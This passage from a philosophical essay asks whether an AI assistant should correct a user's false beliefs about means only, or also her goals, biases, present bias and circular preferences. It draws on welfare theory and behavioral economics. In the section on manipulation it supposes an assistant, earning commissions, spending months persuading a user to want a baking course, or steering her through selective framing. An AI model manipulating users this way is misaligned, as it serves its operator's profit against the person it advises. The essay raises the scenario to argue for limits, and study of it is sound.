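But the same reasoning counts against the other half of the rule, that the assistant shouldn't correct Dana's ends. If authority over ends is only a right to decide, as voters have the right to choose a bad candidate, then Dana keeps that right when the assistant tells her that data analysis is a poor thing to want, because she can listen and carry on. To show that the assistant should keep quiet about her ends, the first premise must mean something much stronger: that her wanting something settles whether it is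 worth wanting, which leaves the assistant no mistake to point out. Hume and Williams would grant that, but many philosophers would not. Without it, her right to decide covers means and ends equally, and anyone who wants to treat the two differently needs another argument.

### Checking what an assistant claims

Other people can see when a claim about means turns out to be false. Suppose an assistant tells a thousand people that the course gives them a 20% chance of a job, and they enroll anyway. About two hundred of them should get jobs. If five hundred do, the assistant was badly wrong, and anyone with the records can show it. Kazeev and Phan recommend testing accuracy in this way, with forecasting scores rather than users' approval, and they point out that flattery can't change an outcome. No such record exists for the claim that a thousand people should want to be something other than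 analysts. Le Grand and New use this point against ends paternalism, writing in a passage Engelen quotes that "experimental evidence does not exist" for identifying where people have the wrong ends.

Assistants make mistakes, and the companies that run them may be tempted to misuse them. If an assistant should correct people only where others can catch such mistakes and misuse, then it should correct only their beliefs about means.

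Dana can't do much of this checking herself. One failure to get a job is compatible with either a 20% or an 80% chance of getting one, and if she takes the advice and skips the course, she will never know what it would have done for her. The checking works when somebody keeps records for a large group of people with similar goals. It works badly for decisions that are rare or whose results take a long time to appear.

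Engelen disputes the claim about ends. He agrees that no objective standard exists for judging them, but thinks a person's own deeper goals can serve as the standard. He imagines being too lazy to get out of bed for a job interview. His desire to stay in bed is a separate goal that conflicts with getting the job, not a badly chosen means to it. He would like to overcome that desire, and would be grateful to anyone who dragged him out. In the same way, we can criticize someone's preference for smoking if she fundamentally wants a long and healthy life.

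That is a real standard, and friends often use it, but it is harder for an outsider to audit because someone must first decide which of the person's goals is the deeper one, and employment records can't be used to decide that. Engelen's examples also make it harder to claim that one is correcting only means. Le Grand and New defend seat-belt laws as means paternalism, but Engelen thinks we fine unbelted drivers at least partly because we disapprove of people who care too little about their own safety. Sunstein himself calls the distinction "important but troubled", and as Engelen notes, he concedes that everything depends on how generally one describes a person's ends. If Dana has told an assistant that she wants a job as a data analyst within a year, its advice is easy to check against that goal, but almost any advice will pass if the assistant records her end as "a good career".

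### Less room for manipulation

Suppose the company behind Dana's assistant earns a commission on baking courses. If the assistant may change her goals, it can spend several months persuading her that she would rather be a baker, sell her the course, and then truthfully report that she got what she wanted. An assistant that is free to change a person's goal can always replace it with one it can meet. Under the means-end rule, the assistant is judged by whether Dana gets a job as an analyst. It could still lie and say that employers like to hire bakers as analysts, but that is a claim about means, and the records would eventually show that it was false.

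This argument assumes that most steering works by changing what people want, but an assistant can also steer people considerably with true statements about means. Dana's choice between the course and the portfolio, for example, depends on which of her two mistakes the assistant corrects. Kazeev and Phan's honesty rule doesn't fully prevent this. It forbids an assistant to be "strategically incomplete" in order to win approval, which doesn't cover leaving things out to earn a commission. They also explicitly allow "framing, emphasis, staging of information" where candor and good results conflict. They could hardly have banned selection altogether, since every answer leaves something out.

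A designer could reduce the problem by requiring the assistant to mention first whatever fact would change the person's choice, and by letting her ask what else the assistant knows. Neither measure removes the assistant's influence over her. The argument depends only on the rule narrowing the directions in which an assistant can push, which it does, because accurate facts about jobs can't make a baking course look like a good route into data analysis.

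### Are the troublesome wishes all derived?

The last argument tries to show that going beyond means is unnecessary. Its premises are these:

1. Only what a person wants for its own sake bears directly on what is good for her.
2. The ill-informed wishes that seem to need idealizing are wishes for means.
3. Discounting false means-end beliefs removes ill-informed wishes for means.

If all three are true, the means-end rule leaves idealization with no ill-informed wishes to improve.

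Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, reports that all sides in the debate over desire theories of well-being seem to accept the first premise. If he wants to turn on his CD player only to hear a band, he is better off only if he hears the band. Fred's wish for box A and Dana's wish for the course are also wishes for a means, and neither counts once we correct the belief behind it.

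Heathwood's own example shows that the second premise is false. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), he imagines badly wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has recently become severely allergic to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so his desire is ill-informed even though it isn't derived from another desire. The standard remedy is to idealize his desires, on the grounds that he wouldn't want the pie if he knew what it would do to him.

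Heathwood thinks the remedy is unnecessary, and he illustrates this with a thirsty man beside a polluted river who might drink or not. If the man's life will end in a few minutes, before he can get sick, it goes better if he drinks, because he quenches his thirst. If he lives on, his life goes worse if he drinks, because being sick frustrates many of his other desires. Drinking is therefore good for him in itself but bad for him overall. This explanation counts only desires he actually has over the course of his life, without asking what a better-informed version of him would want. Heathwood points out that it also avoids assuming that the information would make the desire go away, since a man may know he is allergic to a pie and still crave it.

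The formula for V* gives the same result. Suppose the pie is worth 10 to him, an allergic reaction would be worth −200, and he thinks there is no chance of one when the accurate chance is 90%. Eating the pie seems to be worth 10, but on the accurate forecast it is worth 10 − 0.9 × 200, or −170. His mistake was about what eating the pie would cause, not about the value of the pie itself, so the means-end rule covers it even though the pie wasn't a means to anything. The argument therefore doesn't require all troublesome wishes to be derived, as long as those that aren't have consequences that the person has misjudged and would mind.

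Eden Lin has defended a similar conclusion about *subjectivism*, the view that how well a person's life goes depends entirely on whether she gets what she has favorable attitudes toward. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) summarizes his 2019 paper as arguing that subjectivists needn't say that the attitudes that count are those she would have if she were fully informed, fully rational or otherwise idealized. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, attributes to both Lin and Heathwood the view that misinformed desires count like any others but are often outweighed, because acting on a misinformed desire is more likely to frustrate the person's other desires. Lin himself rejects subjectivism because of what it implies about newborn babies, and Heathwood, for a different reason, says that the simple desire theory is probably false. Still,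 their work gives the means-end rule some support, as evidence that anyone who accepts a desire theory can do without idealization.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, thinks that correcting beliefs about means is not enough. In his example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible, and the marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying. Sobel would give authority only to desires that she forms with an accurate understanding of what their objects are like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the taster cleans her palate between flavors so that she responds to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste.

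Heathwood's theory also implies that the marriage would be bad for her, but for a reason that the means-end rule can't use. On his theory, getting something benefits a person only while she still wants it, and how well her life goes depends partly on desires she doesn't have yet. A bride who soon stops wanting to be married gains little from having married, and all the frustrations of the following years count against the marriage. An assistant that used this theory would have to predict what the woman will want later and, based on that prediction, assign less value to what she wants today. The means-end rule forbids this, just as it forbids assigning less value to Dana's job because it might disappoint her.

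The argument from sufficiency works where the person already cares about what she has failed to foresee. The woman in Sobel's example presumably wants to be happy as well as married, so the assistant can warn her that this marriage would probably make her miserable. If she doesn't care now whether she is miserable later, an assistant following the rule would not try to change her wish, though Heathwood and Sobel would both consider the marriage a mistake, for different reasons.

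Whether that is a fault in the rule depends on why a person's wishes matter. Jian distinguishes being motivated to do something from liking it, as with someone who commits himself to becoming a successful lawyer and then doesn't enjoy legal work. If wishes matter as signs of what we will like, ignorance makes them unreliable, and Sobel's correction makes sense. But if they matter because we have committed ourselves to something, a person who doesn't yet know what the work is like may be just as committed as one who does. Jian thinks that even on the second view some misinformed ends lose their force because nobody could achieve them, such as the wish of late sixteenth-century European explorers to discover the golden kingdom of El Dorado. The means-end rule can handle the explorers' case without correcting their goal, since the accurate chance of success is zero for every voyage, and only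 the downsides are left to weigh.

Philosophers disagree about whether to idealize people's preferences. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers the main objections to counting only informed preferences. But *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues against replacing people's attitudes with those they would have under ideal conditions, even when they formed their attitudes by adapting to oppression. Such adapted preferences are the hardest test for the claim that correcting beliefs about means is enough. A woman who has learned to want very little may be right about everything her actions would lead to, so an assistant following the rule would help her get the little she wants.

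## The regress from false facts to biases and inconsistency

A critic who wants an assistant to enlarge the ambitions of a woman who has learned to want very little is appealing to a standard she may not share. The *regress* objection needs no such standard. It starts from the reason most people would give for telling Dana about her certificate, and argues that the same reason leads much further:

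1. The assistant should correct Dana's false belief about the certificate because she would otherwise fail by her own lights, meaning that she would not get what she herself wants.
2. Biased estimates, plans that favor the present and inconsistent preferences also make people fail by their own lights.
3. A reason for correcting one cause of such failure is a reason for correcting the others.
4. So an assistant that has reason to correct false means-end beliefs also has reason to correct biases, shortsighted plans and inconsistent preferences.

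An assistant that followed this reasoning to its end would serve a fully idealized Dana, with no false beliefs, biases, temptations or inconsistencies. The means-end rule is meant to prevent that idealization.

Writers on paternalism often move from missing information to biases in one sentence. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, calls nudges paternalistic because they may make up for "a lack of information or a behavioral bias". He and the economist Richard Thaler have elsewhere counted a decision as bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Of these four conditions, the means-end rule includes only the one about information.

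The conclusion is only that an assistant has a reason to intervene, so it could have some reason to cure Dana's impatience but a better reason not to try. But if the objection works, it isn't enough to defend stopping at facts by saying that false beliefs make people fail by their own standards.

The two books on paternalism that Engelen reviews list many such failures. The table sorts five of them by what goes wrong in the formula for V*.

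| Failure | How it might affect Dana | What it distorts | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability bias | She judges the course by the few graduates she has heard of | Her forecast, p | Yes |
| Overoptimism | She expects to do far better than other graduates | Her forecast, p | Yes |
| Present bias | She keeps putting off her portfolio | The weight she gives to later outcomes | Doubtful |
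| Status quo bias | She keeps a dull job mainly because she already has it | How much she wants each outcome, or how she chooses | Only if she has misjudged the alternatives |
| Framing effects | She values the same thing differently when someone describes it differently | Whether she has a settled u at all | No |

### Optimism and vivid examples

Availability bias is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose Dana arrived at her 80% by thinking of the five course graduates she had heard of, four of whom have jobs. The brochure tends to leave out graduates without jobs, so her estimate is too high. The assistant can tell her that the accurate figure is 20% without knowing where hers came from, because the formula replaces p with p* whatever caused the error. Her bias does make her fail by her own standards, as the objection says, but the rule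 already allows the assistant to correct her estimate.

Overoptimism is a slightly harder case. Dana might accept that one graduate in five gets a job and still give herself an 80% chance, because she expects to be the one. This is still a means-end belief, since it concerns what the course would do for her, but the records are less conclusive about it. For example, if half of the graduates with her background find jobs, her chance is nearer 50%. The course would then be worth $6,000 to her, still less than the portfolio.

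In both cases the assistant corrects an estimate but not the habit that produced it. The rule doesn't allow the assistant to try to cure Dana's optimism, which would also change how she thinks about her health, her friends and her chances of finishing anything difficult.

Economists also use the word "bias" for giving a probability too much or too little weight in a choice, which isn't a false belief. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and have only her inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments to go on. The doctors would fit a model to her answers that allows for this kind of weighting, then replace the weighted probabilities with the true ones and use the model to choose her treatment.

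Suppose a successful operation is worth 30 to her, dying would leave her 1,000 worse off than success, and she knows that one patient in a hundred dies. The operation is then worth 30 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 20. But she answers as if a 1% risk of death were 5%, which would make the operation worth 30 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −20.

The rule would cover the correction if she believed the risk was 5%, but she doesn't. She may be bad at handling small probabilities, or she may be a cautious person who minds a slight risk of death more than its probability warrants. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, objects that such corrections impose a neutral attitude to risk on people. This is the first case where the regress becomes a real problem, because the patient has her facts right and only her use of them looks wrong.

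### The task that is always for next Monday

Suppose that finishing the portfolio would take Dana one unpleasant day. The day costs her 7, in whatever units measure how much she minds it, and brings her 10 a week later. She is *present-biased*, which here means that she gives full weight to whatever happens today and multiplies everything later by 0.6. On Monday morning, doing the work that day is worth

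0.6 × 10 − 7 = −1

so she puts it off. Doing it the following Monday is worth

0.6 × (10 − 7) = 1.8

so she sincerely plans to do it then. When that Monday comes, the work costs a full 7 again, and she makes the same plan for the week after. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, who review the psychology of preferences in *Constructive Alignment*, cite evidence of present bias in how people time their work, manage their money and follow medical treatment.

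The weight of 0.6 changes what Dana does only if the work pays between 7 and about 11.7. In that range, she plans to do the work and then doesn't. If it paid less, she would never plan to do it, and if it paid more, she would do it on the day.

Dana's one false belief is that she will do the work next Monday. The rule allows the assistant to correct it, perhaps by pointing out that she has said the same thing for six weeks. But once she accepts the point, putting the work off is worth 0 to her instead of 1.8, and doing it today is still worth −1, so she gives up on the portfolio altogether.

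The assistant could more usefully tell her how to commit herself to finishing, for instance by promising a friend $50 if she hasn't finished by next Monday night. That is information about a means, and she would welcome it today. But if she asks the assistant to hold her to the plan, she will want it to let her off when the day comes, and it will have to choose between what she wanted a week earlier and what she wants then.

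If the 0.6 reflected only impatience, it would look like a taste rather than a mistake. Suppose Dana multiplied by 0.6 for each week of delay, instead of once for everything after today. Doing the work today would still be worth −1, and doing it next Monday would be worth 0.6 × (−7) + 0.36 × 10, or −0.6. She would never plan to do the work, so she would have no plan to abandon. This Dana is impatient, but it is hard to say how she fails by her own standards.

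The case for calling present bias a mistake therefore rests on the reversal. A week beforehand, Dana thinks the work is worth doing, and a month afterwards she will probably think so again, but on the day she disagrees. Engelen, who judges passing wishes by a person's deeper goals, would side with her calmer judgment.

But a reversal shows only that two judgments conflict, not which of them is wrong. Infante and colleagues discuss a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger today seems a poor reason for wanting a Mars bar a week later. Still, as Infante and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle whether the apple or the Mars bar is the more rational choice.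 Likewise, Dana makes her plan before she has to spend Monday on it, and she may be too relaxed at that point about how unpleasant it will be.

Some opponents of nudging go further and deny that there is any bias to correct. Sunstein summarizes their view as the thought that perhaps people "really like brownies and fudge". Danny Scoccia, in *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018), thinks it is hard to say whether smoking and overeating are irrational. But he agrees with these critics that Thaler and Sunstein don't take people's true preferences seriously enough. He concludes that nobody can defend such nudges as a means paternalism that defers to people's own ends. The only defense left is that the nudges are prudent, and given what many smokers and overeaters prefer, this will often be ends paternalism.

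An assistant that quietly changes Dana's 0.6 to 1 is open to the same charge, but leaving the 0.6 alone is uncomfortable too. If it is a taste, then under the rule the assistant must accept that she will never build the portfolio, even though every week she plans to. If it is a mistake, it doesn't rest on a false belief, and a defender of the rule has to explain why the assistant should correct her forecasts but not this. I know of no reading of the example that avoids both problems, so present bias is the strongest case for the regress.

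### Three flats and an estate agent

Suppose that Dana gets a job after all and needs somewhere to live. Thoma describes three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Dana compares them two at a time and prefers whichever has more advantages. D beats C on size and commute. E beats D on size and nature. But C beats E on commute and nature, so her preferences are circular.

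Now suppose she has taken flat C, and an estate agent charges $100 each time she switches flats. If each improvement is worth at least $100 to her, she pays to switch to D, then to E, then back to C. This *money pump*, as philosophers call it, leaves her with the flat she started with and $300 less, although she preferred every switch she made.

Dana has no false beliefs about the flats for the assistant to correct. But the assistant can't keep u as it is either, because no single ranking of the flats fits her preferences. A u that fit them would need u(D) > u(C), u(E) > u(D) and u(C) > u(E), which together imply that u(C) is greater than itself.

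The rule does let the assistant tell her where the switches lead, since that is a fact about consequences and she presumably wants to keep her $300. Knowing this may persuade her to stop switching, but it doesn't settle where she should live. To become consistent, she has to reverse one of her three preferences, and each reversal would make a different flat her favorite.

| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking |
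|---|---|
| D over C | C, E, D |
| E over D | D, C, E |
| C over E | E, D, C |

An assistant that repaired Dana's preferences for her would therefore be choosing her flat. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people have consistent preferences, and she thinks money pumps provide the most persuasive case for this. But she argues that it doesn't follow that one particular consistent set is already the person's own. Dana may never have settled how much extra commuting a larger bedroom is worth. Thoma adds that if switching costs nothing, someone who drifts between two flats she can't rank isn't acting against her own interests, so an assistant that intervened would be overcorrecting.

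The same problem arises with ordinary objects. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each of those sums. Their median valuation was $7.12, although both groups could leave with the same things. If an assistant selling a student's belongings online received a $5 offer for her mug, it should accept based on the lower valuation but refuse based on the higher one. The experiment doesn't show which valuation is mistaken.

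Choices between gambles can also be inconsistent without showing which choice should change. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let s be the utility of the smaller prize and b that of the bigger one, with nothing worth 0. The first preference means that s > 0.10b + 0.89s, or 0.11s > 0.10b. The second means that 0.10b > 0.11s. No values of s and b satisfy both. A person can remove the inconsistency by becoming more cautious in the second choice or less cautious in the first, and Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which change would be truer to her.

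The regress extends to inconsistency, because paying $300 to stay in the same flat is plainly a failure by Dana's own standards. But while the assistant can correct her false belief about the certificate by giving her the accurate figure of 20%, no such fact settles which of her circular preferences should change. By her standards, the assistant has a reason to help her out of the circle but no reason to lead her to one flat over another.

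### Could there be evidence about ends?

Le Grand and New limit paternalism to means partly because they think no experiment can identify people who have the wrong ends. Acland (2018), in *The Case for Ends Paternalism*, replies that the principles they use to justify some means paternalism also justify some ends paternalism. Acland argues that steering people away from ends they have chosen may improve their well-being, as they themselves would judge it, if rigorous social science shows that they would prefer not to pursue those ends if they had adequate information or experience, and if certain other conditions hold.

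Suppose researchers follow a thousand people who wanted to be data analysts as an end in itself, and after two years in the job seven hundred of them wish they had aimed at something else. The assistant would then have figures about Dana's ambition similar to its figures about her course. If it corrects her belief about the course because she would otherwise fail by her own standards, it seems to have the same reason to correct her ambition.

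Acland's argument makes it hard to defend the rule by pointing to a lack of evidence, since someone could collect the evidence. Le Grand later acknowledged the argument in a footnote. But although Dana's own u determines what a 20% chance of a job is worth to her, it doesn't determine how much the opinion she may hold in two years should count against the one she holds now. Somebody has to decide that before the survey implies anything about what she should do, and if the assistant decides it, it has gone beyond supplying a fact.

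### Joe in the cafeteria

In economics, *preference purification* means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that it relies on an odd picture of human beings, in which a rational agent with coherent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent sees and interferes with what it does. On this picture, purifying someone's preferences means finding out what the inner agent wanted all along.

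They test the picture with the example of Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and tends to take whichever is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. They ask whether SuperReasoner would ignore the position of the cake.

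Infante and colleagues see no reason why SuperReasoner must have a settled preference between the cake and the fruit. He knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but they know of no procedure that must turn this knowledge into a single ranking. If his reasons leave the matter open, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking whichever is in front of him. If one insists that a rational person must have a settled preference, SuperReasoner might have to adopt one arbitrarily, but an imaginary being's arbitrary preference is hardly one that Joe already had.

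If they are right, the regress doesn't end in a definite, perfectly rational Dana whom the assistant could serve. That helps defenders of the means-end rule, who can say that the last stages of idealization have no definite result. But it is also a problem for them, because the rule requires the assistant to keep a person's u as it is, and what the actual Joe wants seems to depend on where somebody put the cake.

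Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. When energy suppliers offer the same product at different prices, many customers fail to choose the cheapest, and it seems reasonable to call that an error. Anyone can rank the suppliers by price, whatever the customer thinks of them, but there is no comparable way to rank cake and fruit. Their distinction is similar to the one between Dana's forecast and her ambition, but it depends on whether an objective ranking exists.

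Other writers think purification doesn't require the hidden agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, bases purification on structural rationality, and Thoma suggests treating purified preferences as those a person ought to have, given everything in what Williams called her subjective motivational set. Dropping the hidden agent makes the psychology more believable, but it doesn't help with the three flats, because Dana's motivations may support all three repairs equally well.

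### Facts, coherence and later endorsement

The regress also has a counterpart in recent work on AI. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should try to improve a person's well-being within several constraints on how it affects her. One constraint, epistemic integrity, resembles the means-end rule. It requires that the expected error in any belief that shapes her preferences not grow from one moment to the next, and it allows the system to reduce such errors where the evidence is reliable. Kanwal and Tran limit this constraint to factual error and exclude moral disagreement.

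For forecasts, they suggest measuring error with a tool such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If Dana says 80% and the accurate chance is 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.52. If she says 20%, it falls to 0.16. Telling her the truth about the course therefore easily satisfies the constraint.

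But the framework also has constraints that go well beyond facts. One of them, reflective endorsement, sets a limit on how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back at the end of some period. Kanwal and Tran justify it by observing that people may later regret actions that satisfied their immediate preferences, which is nearly the same as the argument about present bias. Suppose that Dana, looking back after a month, gives full weight to both the unpleasantness of Monday's work and its benefit, and thinks that doing it would have been worth 3. If the limit is 1, an assistant that told her everything and then let her skip the work has broken the constraint, though it would have done nothing wrong under the means-end rule.

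Inner coherence concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. In Kanwal and Tran's example, a person works longer hours to support a family and so undermines the commitment that the income was for. Restoring coherence may require her to revise the goal of earning more. The constraint measures the disagreement between her layers at each moment, adds it up over time and keeps the total below a limit:

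Σ γᵗ × D(t) ≤ ε

Here D(t) is the disagreement at time t, a γ below 1 reduces the weight of later conflict, and ε is the limit.

Kanwal and Tran describe ε as the amount of conflict the system may induce, but the sum also counts conflict the system didn't cause. Suppose Dana has always been torn between ambition and a love of free time, with a disagreement of 1 every week. Over a year, with γ at 1, the total is 52. If ε is 40, an assistant that left her unchanged would break the rule. To comply, it would have to make her less torn, which could mean weakening her ambition.

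A further constraint, bounded influence, restricts how far and how fast the assistant may shift Dana's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. The means-end rule restricts the kind of change rather than the amount. If the designers set both limits tightly, one may require the assistant to change Dana while the other requires it to leave her alone. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits for others to set, and acknowledge that setting them involves normative commitments as well as empirical assumptions.

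## Attempts to stop the regress

The regress extends correction from false beliefs to biases and inconsistent preferences, on the grounds that all of them make a person fail by her own standards. Defenders of the means-end rule can answer that the assistant should correct Dana's belief about the certificate partly because it is false. Other replies drop the distinction between means and ends and limit the assistant instead to correcting errors Dana would recognize, offering conclusions she could reach by thinking, or making corrections she has agreed to.

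### Errors and attitudes

One reply is that an assistant can correct only what can be true or false. When the assistant tells Dana that her chance is 20% rather than 80%, it takes the new figure from employment records, but it has no such source for correcting her present bias. The 0.6 by which she multiplies everything after today doesn't describe the world, so it can't be inaccurate, and an assistant that raised it to 1 would itself be choosing the number.

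Falsity alone isn't enough reason to correct a belief either. If Dana is wrong about the capital of Australia, her assistant has no reason to mention it while she is choosing a course. The reply therefore has to require both a false belief and a goal that the belief would make her miss. Present bias and circular preferences also make her miss her goals, but they aren't false beliefs, so the regress stops before it reaches them. A critic will ask why this difference should matter when Dana misses her goal either way. The best answer is that correcting an attitude usually requires someone to decide what Dana should want, while correcting a factual belief does not.

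The economist Douglas Bernheim developed a version of this reply in 2016, as part of a method for judging whether policies make people better off. He separates direct judgments, which are about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which are about the options that lead to those outcomes. In his view, research on human error has discredited many indirect judgments but no direct ones. An economist who objects to someone's direct judgment simply disagrees with that person about what makes a good life.

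Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer her true preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes, which is circular. Bernheim avoids the circularity by first looking for *characterization failure*, when a person's picture of her options conflicts with the information available to her. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples. A red box contains apples and a yellow one contains pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers the pears as bananas and picks the yellow box. This characterization failure makes her choice a mistake only if she would have picked the red box with the contents clearly in mind. If she liked pears more than apples, she would have picked the yellow box anyway, and her choice would not have been a mistake.

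On this account, regret alone doesn't show that someone made a mistake. If Norma opens the box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may just have changed her mind, but if she says she forgot about the pears, she has identified an error. Similarly, in the imaginary survey where seven hundred of a thousand analysts wished they had aimed at another career, their regret would count against their original choice only if they had misunderstood something about the job when they chose it.

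Bernheim's definition is narrower than the means-end rule in one way. Suppose Dana got her 80% estimate from a brochure and had no access to the employment records. Her estimate may have been a fair reading of what she knew. If so, there was no characterization failure, but the assistant would still correct her under the rule. This difference disappears once the assistant shows her the records.

His method can also work when nobody knows the accurate chances. Norma is willing to pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She recalls passing 70% of her earlier science tests, but she passed 90%. When reminded of this, she is willing to pay $80. She had been underconfident, and nobody had to estimate her chance of passing this test to find that out.

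Economists who model present bias usually treat the plan a person makes in advance as her real preference. Bernheim points out that the same model fits the opposite view, that people are happiest living in the moment and think too much when they plan ahead. He suspects that economists who favor the usual reading may work too hard themselves and want other people to do the same. He makes an exception for addiction because he has evidence that the addict's forecasts are faulty, and her changes of mind alone would not have been enough. Addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that it exaggerates the connection.

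When a person's choices conflict and none of them rests on a misunderstanding, Bernheim leaves the conflict unresolved. He calls one option better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Dana chooses to work on her portfolio when she plans a week ahead but chooses not to on the day, so neither option counts as better. If one student valued a coffee mug at both $3.12 and $7.12, Bernheim would conclude that the mug is worth something between the two and would have no advice about a $5 offer.

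This reply saves the means-end rule, but its defenders have to accept that Dana is making no mistake once she knows that she will put the portfolio off again next Monday, even if she never builds it. They also have to accept that the patient who knows an operation carries a 1% risk of death, and treats it as if it were 5%, is making no mistake. Many people will feel that Dana still needs help. Under the rule, the assistant may suggest ways for her to commit herself, but it may not treat her reluctance as an error.

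Bernheim also describes an adviser whose approach resembles the most modest version of the rule. In his example, a man named Norman saves nothing for retirement when left to himself, but would save 10% of his income after seeing advertisements that show happy retirees on cruise ships. Bernheim would instead rely on the choice Norman makes after working through the decision with an expert, who explains the consequences of each option without recommending any. Norman then saves 8%.

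An experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues suggests that such an adviser should check whether its explanation is what changes the person's decision. The researchers taught people about compound interest and compared how much each person would pay for the same investment described in two ways, for instance as $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days or as $24 in 15 days. The lesson moved people's valuations in the right direction, but on the whole their decisions got no better. The explanations improved their understanding, but only the motivational parts of the lesson changed their behavior, and they did so indiscriminately. An assistant might similarly talk Dana out of the course without helping her understand anything about it.

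### Errors a person would recognize

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano contrasts two ways an AI might learn what someone wants. An ambitious system learns her preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow, and it may take steps she would never have thought of. A narrow system learns what she is trying to do now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It doesn't replace her short-term aims with very different ones that would better serve her long-term values, though it may help her correct "some errors that I would be able to recognize as such" (the *recognition test*).

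The test permits some corrections that the means-end rule doesn't, such as correcting a slip in Dana's arithmetic that she would see once shown the sum. It also excludes some corrections that the rule permits. Suppose the 20% figure comes from a statistical analysis that Dana can't follow, and she trusts the graduates she has met more. Her belief is false, but the test excludes correcting it because she wouldn't recognize it as false.

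This second difference grows as machines improve. An assistant that forecasts the labor market far better than any person might work out that Dana's best route into data analysis is a year at a veterinary clinic, but be unable to explain why in terms she could check. The formula would select the clinic because it has the highest V*, but the recognition test would rule it out, and Dana would lose the benefit of the better plan. Christiano raises this problem himself. He expects people will eventually want to use plans much better than their own, and doubts that anything short of the ambitious approach would be enough.

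He still thinks the narrow approach can do more than it seems to. People have some clear instrumental goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, that a machine could pursue with all its ingenuity. A machine might also correct errors in someone's deliberation without knowing what she will conclude. And people who work with assistants may learn to form sophisticated plans themselves. Dana's assistant could teach her enough about hiring to see the point of the clinic. But then the result of the test depends on how much teaching it allows, and enough skilled teaching might lead a person to "recognize" errors she never made.

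### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

Several experiments have examined whether people regard inconsistent choices as errors. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had 110 people, mostly students, choose between gambles for real money. The subjects first decided, for each of several abstract rules, whether to have it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices in which they were likely to break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave both unchanged.

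The rules included *consistency* (someone who picks one gamble over another should always do so), *transitivity* (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C; Dana's preferences among the flats violate this rule) and *independence*, which people violate in the Allais paradox. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered subjects the opposite of each rule, to find out whether they would accept any rule they were shown.

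| Rule | Subjects who accepted it | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six rules | About 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposites | About 10% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, subjects changed both or made changes that didn't remove the conflict. Accepting a rule didn't make them more likely to follow it. Of those who accepted consistency, 46% broke it at least once. But when they saw this, they nearly always blamed the choice and never the rule alone, as one would hope given the recognition test.

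The results for independence and in the last row are less encouraging. In a fifth of the conflicts with the absurd rule in the last row, subjects changed their gambles to obey it, so some of the other revisions probably reflect obedience too. Nielsen and Rehbeck also repeated the independence part online with 500 people. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If changing the choice were a sign of insight, we would expect the opposite pattern.

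Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. The students saw the same investment problem described in different ways, then looked again at pairs of answers that should match under standard theory. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them returned and repeated the exercise. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and their circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%.

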